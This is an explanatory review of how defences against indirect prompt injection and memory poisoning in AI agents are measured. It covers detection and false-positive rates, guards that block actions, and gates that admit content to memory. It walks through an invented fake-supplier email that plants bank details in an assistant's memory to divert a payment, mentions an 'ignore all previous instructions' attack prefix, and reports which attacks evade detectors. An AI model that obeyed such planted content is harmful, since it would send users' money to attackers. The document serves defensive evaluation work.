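# Measuring the defences of AI agents: detection of suspicious content, false positives, blocked actions and poisoned memory

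## What do the four rates measure, and where in an agent do they apply?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment system. The text a tool returns, called the tool output, joins the user's request in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to work out its next step. Outsiders write much of the tool output. For example, anyone with the user's address can send an email. A language model has no built-in way to tell its user's words from a stranger's once both are in the context, so an attacker can hide instructions for the agent in an email or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack under the name indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They listed email among its delivery routes and noted that an injection copied into memory could outlast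 the session in which it arrived.

Many agents now keep a memory between sessions. Memory poisoning is an attack that gets harmful content into that memory so that it affects later sessions. Developers place checks against both attacks at several points in the agent, and four rates describe how well the checks work: the share of malicious content they detect on arrival, the share of harmless content they wrongly flag, the share of unauthorised high-risk actions they block, and the share of poisoned content they keep out of trusted memory. Trusted memory is the stored content that the agent may use to decide how to act.

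### One email, from inbox to payment

Take an assistant that works for a small company. It reads the company's email, pays invoices through a banking tool and keeps notes between sessions. A paper merchant invoices the company every month. In March an attacker writes to the company in the merchant's name, with a short and polite message: the merchant has changed banks, the new account number is below, please use it for all future invoices. (The case is invented, but Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use a close relative of it, an email that passes off the forwarding of invoices to an outside address as the user's own preference.)

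The message reaches the assistant when it calls the email tool to sort the morning's email. An ingestion screen can act at this point, before the agent reads or stores anything. The screen is often a small classifier that scores how closely each text resembles an injection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a set-up in which the screen scores every tool output. If it flags one, the system either drops that output or stops the task and asks a person.

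Suppose the screen passes the message and the assistant reads it, but does nothing because no invoice is due. If the assistant had no memory, the attack would end there. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which lasts only as long as the session, from its long-term memory, which later sessions can draw on. Long-term memory can hold facts, records of how past tasks went, and procedures for doing a task again. The agent may save something there because someone tells it to, or because the developer gave it a standing rule to save whatever looks useful. It may also save a summary of a long conversation when its context fills up, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The standing rule is enough for this attack, because a bookkeeping assistant should record a supplier's new bank details.

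How much harm the note can do depends on how much authority the agent gives to stored notes. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, studied OpenClaw, an agent that reloads its memory files at the start of each session without labels for who supplied what, so a stranger's claim carries the same weight as the owner's instruction. Their alternative divides memory into zones. One holds the user's policy, which no part of the agent can edit. A trusted zone holds facts that may guide action, and an untrusted zone holds claims from outside, each with its source. A claim is promoted from the untrusted zone to the trusted one only after a separate process, the promotion gate, has checked it against the policy and existing trusted memory. For the merchant's supposed new account, the gate would look for confirmation in a place the attacker cannot write to. It would find none and leave the note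 in the untrusted zone, where the agent could consult it but not use it to decide where to send money.

Promotion can also mean moving a note from one agent's private memory into a shared one, as in *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where several agents work together. Agents that never saw the original email can then retrieve the note. The system can also quarantine a note, which keeps it on file but inactive. In an agent with an undivided memory, storing a note also promotes it, because everything in the store counts as trusted.

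In April the real merchant's invoice arrives and the user asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant retrieves the account number from its notes and proposes a payment to the attacker, who has done nothing since March. In *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, a practitioner's account, Schneider (2026) stresses this gap between sessions because a monitor that checks either one alone may detect nothing unusual.

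The remaining defence is the action guard, which checks a proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calls this position the chokepoint, because a guard there can veto an action regardless of what the model has accepted as true. Some of the guards Shaw tests would struggle with this payment. Limiting the assistant to the tools its task requires would not stop it, because paying an invoice requires the payment tool. A second model that compares the call with the user's request may find that they match. A list of approved account numbers would stop the payment.

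### Counting right and wrong decisions

A screen can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and the usual way to lay these out is a table called a confusion matrix. Say a tester sends the assistant 200 malicious emails and 800 benign ones, with these (invented) results:

| | Screen flags the email | Screen passes the email |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (200) | 150 true positives | 50 false negatives |
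| Benign (800) | 40 false positives | 760 true negatives |

The suspicious-ingestion detection rate is the number of malicious items flagged divided by the number of malicious items that arrived, here 150 / 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the number of benign items flagged divided by the number of benign items screened, here 40 / 800, or 5%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so it gives no information about the other kind of email. The share of flags that are mistaken is a different measure. It is 40 / 190 here, and would be different if the tester had mixed in fewer attacks.

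The blocked high-risk action rate counts actions rather than content. It is the number of unauthorised high-risk actions that the guard stopped, divided by the number that the agent attempted. The tester has to define "high-risk" and "unauthorised" before the test begins. "High-risk" needs a list, which for the bookkeeping assistant might include payments, sending files outside the company and deleting records. "Unauthorised" means that the user neither asked for the action nor agreed to it. The tester can only judge that from the details of the call, because a payment to the attacker uses the same tool as a payment to the merchant, and perhaps the same amount.

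The word "attempted" matters most to the arithmetic, because the guard's rate leaves out attacks that the model ignored. Suppose we send the 200 malicious emails again with the screen off, and the model ignores 140 of them and proposes a wrong payment in the other 60. If the guard stops 54 of those payments, its rate is 54 / 60, or 90%. Although 194 of the 200 emails, or 97%, led to no loss, this was mostly because the model ignored them. Shaw's test software records every blocked call because an attack that the guard stopped would otherwise look the same as one that the agent never attempted.

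The promotion-prevention rate is calculated in the same way, by dividing the number of poisoned candidates the gate refused by the number that reached the promotion decision. An email that the screen drops never becomes a candidate, so a change to the screen can change the gate's rate even if the gate stays the same. Suppose a gate refuses 90 of 100 poisoned notes, and the company then installs a screen that removes the 60 crudest, all of which the gate would have refused. The gate now refuses 30 of 40, so its rate drops from 90% to 75%, although the same ten notes get into trusted memory as before.

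### Why each rate needs a partner

A defence that flags every email, blocks every payment and promotes nothing scores 100% on detection, blocked actions and promotion prevention, but the assistant cannot do its job. Of the four rates, only the false-positive rate reveals this problem, at 100%, and it covers just the screen.

Such mistakes can happen without an attacker. Liu describes a banking task with no malicious content in which the password tool returned a plain confirmation that the password had changed. A widely used detector scored that confirmation as certain to be an injection. A system that drops whatever the detector flags would have failed the task.

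The action guard needs an equivalent rate, which is the number of authorised high-risk actions it blocked divided by the number the agent attempted. Shaw reports a related measure, the false-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless test tasks in which the agent did not complete all the required tool calls. This measure is less specific, because an agent can also miss a call through its own incompetence or because the test left out a file. On one benchmark, Shaw found a high false-rejection rate for an agent with no defence, so a defence could not have caused those failures. The simplest way to see how much of the rate is due to the guard is to run the tests with the guard switched off as well.

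For the promotion gate, the partner rate is the number of useful facts promoted divided by the number that reached the promotion decision. It should be high, whereas the other two partner rates should be low. Ma and colleagues checked it by planting harmless facts in the same form as the attacker's email and then looking for them in trusted memory, so a gate that refused everything from outside would have failed the test. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) also want evaluators to report the acceptance of legitimate writes separately.

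Paired rates have to be measured at the same settings. For a screen, this means the same operating point, which is the score threshold above which it flags content. If the detection rate comes from a strict threshold and the false-positive rate from a lenient one, the pair doesn't describe any screen that could be run.

### Other names for the same things

The four rates have no standard names. Some papers use the textbook terms. *AgentArmor* (2025), which describes a defence that analyses the record of an agent's steps, reports a true-positive rate, also called recall, and a false-positive rate. Others report failure rates, such as the two in *RuntimeTickets* (2026). Its overlook rate is the share of attack runs in which the defence let an injected message go out, and its overkill rate is the share of harmless runs in which the defence blocked the message the user wanted. *Agent-Sentry*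 (2026) reports an attack block rate, the share of all malicious traces (records of single runs) in which the defence blocked the attack at or before the harmful step.

The terms for measuring memory poisoning are less settled. Yang and colleagues measure an insertion success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker's text appears in memory after the session, whether word for word, reworded or in part. Ma and colleagues also measure insertion, and add a crossing success rate for claims that then enter trusted memory. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) covers skills, which are packaged procedures that an agent can load. Its malicious admission rate is the share of malicious skills that a repository accepts.

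| Rate | Nearest terms in the literature | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-ingestion detection rate | Recall or true-positive rate (Liu; *AgentArmor*) | *AgentArmor* counts attacks such as malicious tool calls as well as suspicious text |
| False-positive rate | False-positive rate (Liu); overkill rate, when the defence is a scanner (*RuntimeTickets*) | The unit may be an item, a run or a whole task |
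| Blocked high-risk action rate | Attack block rate (*Agent-Sentry*) | Divides by all malicious traces and counts earlier blocks |
| Authorised actions wrongly blocked | False-rejection rate (Shaw); overkill rate (*RuntimeTickets*) | Shaw's rate can include the model's own failures |
| Promotion-prevention rate | 100% minus crossing success rate (Ma and colleagues) or malicious admission rate (*Agent Skill Security*) | Crossing success divides by all trials, including any in which the claim was never stored |
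| Promotion-prevention rate, undivided memory | 100% minus insertion success rate (Yang and colleagues) | Divides by all runs, and partial copies count as insertions |

### What attack success rate leaves out

Papers most often report a fifth figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Papers define that goal differently. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark on which many later tests build, an attack succeeds when the agent carries out the malicious action. Dash and colleagues count a success as soon as the attacker's instruction is in memory, so the merchant email succeeds in March by their definition but not by AgentDojo's. Yang and colleagues also measure behavioural reach, the share of runs in which the attacker gets what he wants in at least one later session. By that measure, the email succeeds in April.

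The denominator also varies. Dash and colleagues calculate how often a poisoned note influences a later session using only cases where the note got into memory, so their rate is not the chance that a given email leads to harm. For one published attack, Lin and colleagues list a success rate of 76.6% among cases where the agent retrieved the poisoned note, but 35.6% overall. They warn readers not to compare such rates across papers.

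Even with an agreed definition, an attack success rate doesn't show which defence stopped the attacks that failed. Suppose two companies each receive 100 emails like the merchant's and each loses two payments, giving both an attack success rate of 2%. At the first, the screen flagged the other 98. At the second, the model happened to ignore the other 98 and the defences had almost nothing to do, so the company could lose its protection overnight by changing to a different model. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) avoids this problem by sorting every test run into one of four outcomes: the model refuses, it delivers part of the malicious content, the agent's controls intercept the action, or the attack gets through. An attack success rate can also miss the failure of one defence if the attack fails at a later step. When Ma and colleagues removed the cross-check from their promotion gate,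 claims from one class of attack entered trusted memory in 21 of 30 trials, but the attack reached its goal in only 2, so the attack success rate alone would have made the gate look nearly sound.

Attack success rate also doesn't show whether a defence makes the agent less useful, since it counts only attacks. An assistant that is switched off scores 0%. *AgentDojo* therefore reports it alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes correctly, measured both with and without attacks. Ma and colleagues point out that some attacks succeed without disrupting the user's task, as when an assistant sends the right email but also secretly copies the attacker. AgentDojo's utility under attack would count that run as a failure, because it requires the task to be completed without harmful side effects, whereas ZoneClaw's utility counts it as a success.

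## How is the detection rate for suspicious content measured?

A tester can measure an ingestion screen without running an agent. The tester collects malicious and benign items, passes each one to the detector (the classifier that does the screening) and counts how many of the malicious items it flags. The tester must first decide what counts as one item, where the items come from, who labels them as malicious or benign, and how high a score must be for the screen to flag an item. These decisions can affect the measured detection rate more than the choice of detector does. PIGuard, a detector discussed below, finds 95% of the attacks in one test and 2% in another, at the same false-positive rate.

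### What counts as one item

When the bookkeeping assistant sorts email, one call to the email tool might return thirty messages. The screen could score the whole tool output, each message, or chunks of a fixed length. If it scores the whole output and drops what it flags, the assistant loses all thirty messages when one suspicious message triggers the flag. Scoring each message avoids that, but each harmless message then adds a chance of a false alarm.

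Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, worked out how much the unit matters. They tested detectors for agents that browse the web, and their unit was a text segment, such as one comment on a page. Five detectors combined, with a flag from any one of them counting, wrongly flagged 2.48% of benign comments and issue reports. The pages held 6.717 such segments on average. If mistakes on different segments are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean page is

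1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 0.155

or 15.5%, with the same detectors and the same text. Larger units raise the detection rate too, partly for a bad reason: a page with an injection counts as detected even if the segment that set off the alarm was a harmless one.

Many detectors process only 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so they miss an injection further down a long page unless the tester splits the text. The developers of Sheltron, a small detector from 2026, recommend scoring overlapping windows and keeping the highest score, which gives a long text more chances to be flagged than a short one. Testers can also count whole tasks or sessions, treating each as flagged if anything in it was flagged.

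### Finding malicious items, and benign ones to match

Testers often take their attacks from two collections that were built to find out whether language models obey injections, rather than to test detectors. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) built BIPIA, described in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. It has 250 malicious instructions, which they inserted at the beginning, middle or end of emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to coding questions. Half of the attack types are for training defences and the other half for testing them. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, wrote 62 attacker instructions, such as unlocking the user's front door, and put each one into the output of 17 tools, which makes 1,054 cases. An enhanced version of each case opens with an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions,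 so a detector could catch it by that line alone.

A detector test also needs benign items, and a poor choice of them can make a high score meaningless. Mozilla.ai's comparison *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) took its attacks from BIPIA's emails and tables and its benign items from a collection of chat prompts. PIGuard flagged 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks, and Mozilla.ai called it effective. But all of the attacks and none of the benign items were inside emails or tables, so a detector that flagged anything formatted like an email would have done well on the email test.

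Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that detectors pick up such shortcuts. He pooled 18 datasets, several of them wholly malicious or wholly benign, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it read each text. One dataset consists of benign emails from the company Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when its training data included others from the same dataset, and 17.4% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. A separate classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector can classify many texts correctly by learning that texts from one source are safe and texts from another are not.

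The remedy is to make the benign items resemble the malicious ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of web pages in *BrowseSafe++*. They started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read, kept each injection word for word, rewrote the rest of the page to remove private details, and made a second copy without the injection. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 carry injections from live websites. Both copies in a pair have the same topic and layout, so a detector cannot use either to tell them apart.

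Real pages do not come with labels, however. Chen and colleagues started with pages that an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had picked out. They then had three language models judge each page twice and kept pages with at least four votes out of six. This process left out injections subtle enough to escape both filters, so detection rates on this benchmark are probably higher than they would be on everything attackers put online.

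The benchmark's test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked pages, so detection rates can be calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues report. When asked whether a page's HTML contained an injection, GPT-6 Astra detected about 97% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 detected about 80% and wrongly flagged 4%. These figures do not show which model is the better detector, because the two models make different trade-offs between missed attacks and false positives.

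### From scores to a rate

Most detectors give each item a score between 0 and 1 and flag items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and better detectors have curves that rise higher between the two.

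The area under this curve, called the AUROC or AUC, summarises it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC is convenient because it can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but this also means it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use.

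A detector with a higher AUROC can find fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate, as in this invented example with two detectors and 1,000 benign items. The first detector scores 20 of the benign items above every attack and the other 980 below every attack, so its AUROC is 0.98. If we can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, or ten items, the threshold has to lie among those 20 items, above every attack, and the detector finds no attacks. The second detector scores 70% of the attacks above every benign item and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC is only 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, but at the same false-positive rate it finds just over 70% of the attacks.

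The same happens with real detectors. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, found that Meta's first Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC on their benchmark than a rival, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but detected fewer of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (12.8% against 20.4%). Another detector, Sheltron, can take the user's request as an extra input, though its developers do not document this use. Liu reports that adding the request raised Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo's tool outputs from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%, so choosing by AUROC alone would have lost more than half of the detections.

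For this reason, researchers increasingly report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 1%. The tester sorts the benign scores, finds the threshold that only 1% of them reach, and counts the malicious items at or above it. This threshold can be far from the usual default of 0.5. Jacob and colleagues measured a 2.9% false-positive rate for Prompt Guard at the default, and had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the rate down to about 1%.

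The 1% false-positive rate is an arbitrary target, and an agent that reads thousands of harmless items a day may need a lower one. Jacob and colleagues' best detector found 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate but 47.5% at 0.05%. A stricter target also needs more benign data. With 585 benign items, the threshold for 1% depends on the six or so that score highest, so one unusual item can change it substantially.

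A language model that answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust, and its balance between detections and false positives can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. Fomin tested four prompts with the same model on indirect injections and benign texts. With one prompt, the model detected 11% of the injections with a false positive rate of 1.4%. With another, which cast it as a security analyst, it detected 93% with a false positive rate of 18.9%. To get an adjustable threshold, Liu uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its first word as a score.

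A model's detection rate in such a test is also a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models a task on each attacked page and, separately, asked them whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model flagged the page when asked.

Measuring the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate does not correct for badly chosen test items. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a classifier that reads an agent's internal state while the agent looks at screenshots. The classifier separated attacked screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, and its false-positive rate was 0.5% at a 95% detection rate. However, follow-up checks with harmless, visually similar overlays suggested that the classifier might be reacting to extra text on the screen rather than to anything malicious in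 it.

### Testing detectors on an agent's own tool outputs

Liu's study is the most direct test so far of whether benchmark scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent. It covers fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, most of them small classifiers, and two general-purpose language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters prompted to do the same job. The prompted models, which Liu calls judges, receive the user's request along with the tool output and classify whether the output contains an attempt to steer the assistant beyond that request.

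The benign items had to be tool outputs known to contain no attack. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran those calls in the clean environment, without a language model, and recorded 339 outputs from 97 tasks. He did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and recorded 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks.

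For the malicious items, Liu planted attacks in AgentDojo's environment and replayed the same calls. He labelled an output injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean environment, and benign otherwise. Using three of AgentDojo's attack templates, he obtained 432 injected and 585 benign outputs. τ-bench has no place for attacks, so he added InjecAgent's instructions to product names in the retailer's catalogue, text that an outside seller could plausibly write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

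Liu first tried searching each output for the attack text. This failed because AgentDojo re-wraps and escapes long text when it formats a tool's output, so the attack no longer matched the original string. The search labelled every output with one of the three templates as benign. If a detector had correctly flagged those outputs, the flags would have counted as false positives, and the outputs would have been left out of the denominator of the detection rate.

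Liu's third test used BIPIA's emails, tables and coding answers, with and without attacks from the half meant for testing. The table gives results for some of the detectors. Detection rates are measured with the false-positive rate set to 1% on the same test. The false-positive rates in the table are measured on clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
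|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
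| JasperLS | 4.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 78.5% | 93.1% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold it detects 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flags 20% of the benign outputs. When the threshold is high enough to prevent these false positives, it detects almost none of the attacks. The two prompted models detected 57.4% and 55.3% of attacks on AgentDojo, and 54.3% and 78.3% on τ-bench. These rates are respectable for models with no special training, but lower than those of the best dedicated detectors.

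Liu compared the orderings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the detectors identically, −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when neither ranking helps predict the other. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. A correlation of 0.01 means that, of two detectors picked at random, the one that did better on BIPIA has about an even chance of doing better on AgentDojo. With only fifteen detectors, none of the three correlations is statistically significant, so a modest real relationship is still possible. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also found that the best detector changed from one test setting to the next, and that a simple model based on the words in a text stayed competitive in one of the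 harder settings.

False-positive rates carried over much better between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The rates ranged from zero to over 90%, but their correlation across the benchmarks was 0.67, so a detector that raised fewer false alarms than another on one usually did so on the other. False-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict the rates on tool output. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the two kinds of tool output.

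The result also depends on whether outputs or tasks are counted. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs, and an AgentDojo task has about three and a half outputs on average. ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks and PIGuard 59.8%, although each flagged only about 30% of the outputs. Horizon-Labs would have blocked no tasks.

### What the detectors had already seen

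PIGuard's developers publish its training data, so Liu could search it for material from the benchmarks. He found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which were complete emails, tables and coding answers, with and without attacks. They included 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. None of the attacks from the test half were there, so the developers did not cheat, and the two halves stayed separate as Yi and colleagues intended. But the same people wrote the attacks in both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of document. When Liu counted the attacks from both halves, PIGuard detected 97.9%, only slightly more than the 95.1% it detected on the test half alone. A score on the test half therefore shows how well a detector handles material similar to its training data, and is little evidence of how well it would protect an agent whose tools return something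 else.

Liu used InjecAgent to check whether PIGuard relies on memorised attack phrases. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs that carried one of the other nine. Nine unseen instructions is a small sample, but there is no sign that having an instruction in the training data helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool output.

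Horizon-Labs is the opposite case. Its developers publish the script that assembles its training data, and Liu searched the five of its public datasets that contain injections planted in documents and tool responses. He found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo templates, yet the detector led both agent benchmarks. Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs with the same form as their training inputs. The explanation fits both detectors well, but they are the only two whose training data he could examine. His searches could also find only exact copies, so they would have missed paraphrased attacks.

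Detectors that researchers trained themselves give similar results. *WAInjectBench* reports that a small classifier trained on one web attack detected 90% of that attack and none of the others. This may also explain why Sheltron's detection rate is 20.1% on AgentDojo, while its developers report 99% on their internal test set and 94% on a mixture of public ones, at the default threshold. Buyers usually see figures like the developers', which can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well a detector handles other attacks.

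### Format and attack goals

Changing the form of an input can change a detector's results even when the content stays the same. AgentDojo's tools return records in which each value has a label, such as "message" or "amount". When Liu removed the labels and left the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate barely changed. Sheltron takes the type of text as part of its input, and declaring the text a tool result instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

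A tester who gets such a setting wrong will therefore report a detection rate that reflects the mistake rather than the detector's ability. But better formatting does not make up for training a detector on the wrong material. With the labels removed, PIGuard still found only 3.0% of the AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Chen and colleagues found that page format affected detection in much larger models. They presented each web page as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) and as an accessibility tree (the page outline that software for blind users relies on), and checked that the injection survived in all three. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and worse on the other two. The open model GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.7% of the attacks in its best format, and 87.7% in at least one of the three. Testers should use the format the agent reads.

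An average detection rate also hides which attacks get through. BIPIA sorts its text attacks by goal: a distorted answer, a specific harmful result, or an unrelated task the user never asked for. Detectors did worst on the unrelated tasks. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, found 93% of them, the first Prompt Guard found 39%, and no other approach found more than 20%. Sheltron detected 87% of the attempts to distort the answer but only 16% of the code attacks that alter the user's system. One of the prompted models detected 61% of those code attacks but only 1% of the attempts to distort the answer. The model was asked about unwanted actions, and Liu did not try other wordings, so the wording may account for some of that gap.

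How much these gaps matter depends on the agent. An attack that makes the bookkeeping assistant do an unrelated, harmless task is a nuisance, but one that makes it pay a stranger loses money. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take some action, so a high score there is relevant to payments, but it doesn't measure whether a defence detects attacks that make the agent leave information out of a summary. AgentDojo also has no attack like the merchant's email, which states a false fact and looks like ordinary business.

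A detector's overall detection rate can change substantially with the mix of attacks alone. In the *WAInjectBench* tests, a detector that prompts GPT-4o found 95.6% of the instructions in one set of malicious web text but 0.9% of those in another set, where they appeared in pop-ups. Its overall rate was 27.7%, and would have been much higher if the benchmark had contained fewer pop-ups.

Liu's results have similar limits. Both agent benchmarks are simulations that return tidy records, whereas real tools return long documents and messy web pages. On τ-bench he chose where to put the attacks, and placing them in product reviews or messages from sellers might have favoured other detectors. He could not include detectors available only as a paid service. The attacks are fixed texts from public collections, and an attacker who adapted to the detectors would lower the detection rates.

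Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used for the test. This favours the detectors, because in practice a company has to choose its threshold before it knows what will arrive. Jacob and colleagues did the same and later wrote that they should have used separate data. Reusing the data matters most where a few benign items decide the threshold. One of Liu's prompted models detected 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks, but the 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2% because the threshold depended on a handful of high-scoring benign outputs.

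## How often does a defence flag harmless content, and what does that cost?

A detector's false-positive rate depends heavily on the harmless text in the test. For example, three groups have tested ProtectAI v2, a small open classifier from 2024, on different material. Liu used ordinary prose and tool outputs. *InjecGuard* (Li and a different Liu, 2024) used harmless sentences that contain typical attack words. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used harmless prompts about security and related topics.

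| Harmless text | Share that ProtectAI v2 flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 8.3% | Shire and Kim |
| README files from software projects | 9.8% | Liu |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% | Liu |
| Security-related prompts written for the test | 41.0% | Shire and Kim |
| Sentences with attack words | 43.4% | Li and Liu |
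| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% | Liu |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.5% on ordinary prose, and a company that used the detector to screen tool outputs could still lose a third or two thirds of them. Testing on prose can also overstate how often a detector flags harmless tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of Liu's ordinary text but 0.9% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

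Agents read a lot of harmless text that is written as instructions. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), a study of attacks through tool descriptions, left out a well-known detector, DataSentinel, because it produced false positives on benign descriptions. It probably flagged them because they are commands, such as "Execute the SQL statement". In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested a content filter on 500 harmless passages and found a false-positive rate of 8.2%. Most of the mistakes in their tests involved instruction-like text, such as documentation of system commands.

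Users' preferences are even harder to tell from attacks, because the wording can be the same. A user might tell an assistant "from now on, reply in metric", and Dash and colleagues list "always", "from now on" and "the user prefers" among the phrases that attackers use to get text into memory. A screen that checks only the wording can't separate the two; it would also need information about who wrote the text. A test for an agent with memory should therefore include real preferences, in every channel through which they arrive, but none of the tests in the table targets them.

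### Harmless sentences with attack words

Li and Liu use the term "over-defence" for a detector flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. One of their examples is a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning in some code. They built a test set, NotInject, to measure the problem.

Li and Liu first ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary requests, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words with no particular link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 339 harmless sentences using the remaining words, 113 with one of them, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked every sentence by hand.

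Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of the 339 harmless sentences, and two older open detectors flagged about 95%. Li and Liu compare the detectors' accuracies with the 50% that random guessing would give, but that comparison means little on a set with no attacks, where a detector that never flags anything scores 100%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged one sentence, but it found only 28% of the attacks in a companion test.

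To reduce false positives in their own detector, InjecGuard (now called PIGuard), Li and Liu trained it once and then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an injection, so any token that the detector classified as an attack pointed to a shortcut it had learned. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around those tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with the sentences added. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and its detection rate rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. The false-positive rate had been 24.8% before they added training attacks in formats such as emails and tables, so they had introduced some of the false positives they later removed.

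The improvement carried over only partly to agents. ProtectAI v2 flags more than three times as many NotInject sentences as PIGuard does. PIGuard also flags far fewer harmless tool outputs from τ-bench, but the two have almost equal rates on those from AgentDojo. PIGuard's false alarm on a password confirmation, described earlier, had nothing to do with words like "ignore", so a test built around such words would not have predicted it.

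Some newer models do very well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Others still flag more harmless sentences as the number of attack words rises. A guard model called Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three.

### Harmless prompts about security

A language model wrote NotInject's sentences on request. Shire and Kim also took 872 harmless prompts from three public collections of chats and instructions. They selected these by topic, such as security or system prompts, not by whether a detector had flagged them. They added 600 prompts of their own in eight equal groups, including security education, descriptions of attacks and role-play.

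If some of these 1,472 prompts were really attacks, correct flags would be counted as false positives. The first author rechecked 200 of the prompts and confirmed 197 as benign. A second annotator, who saw neither the labels nor the detectors' results, gave the same verdict on 199 of the 200. Both annotators worked on the project, so this was not an outside audit, but mislabelled prompts are too rare to explain the results.

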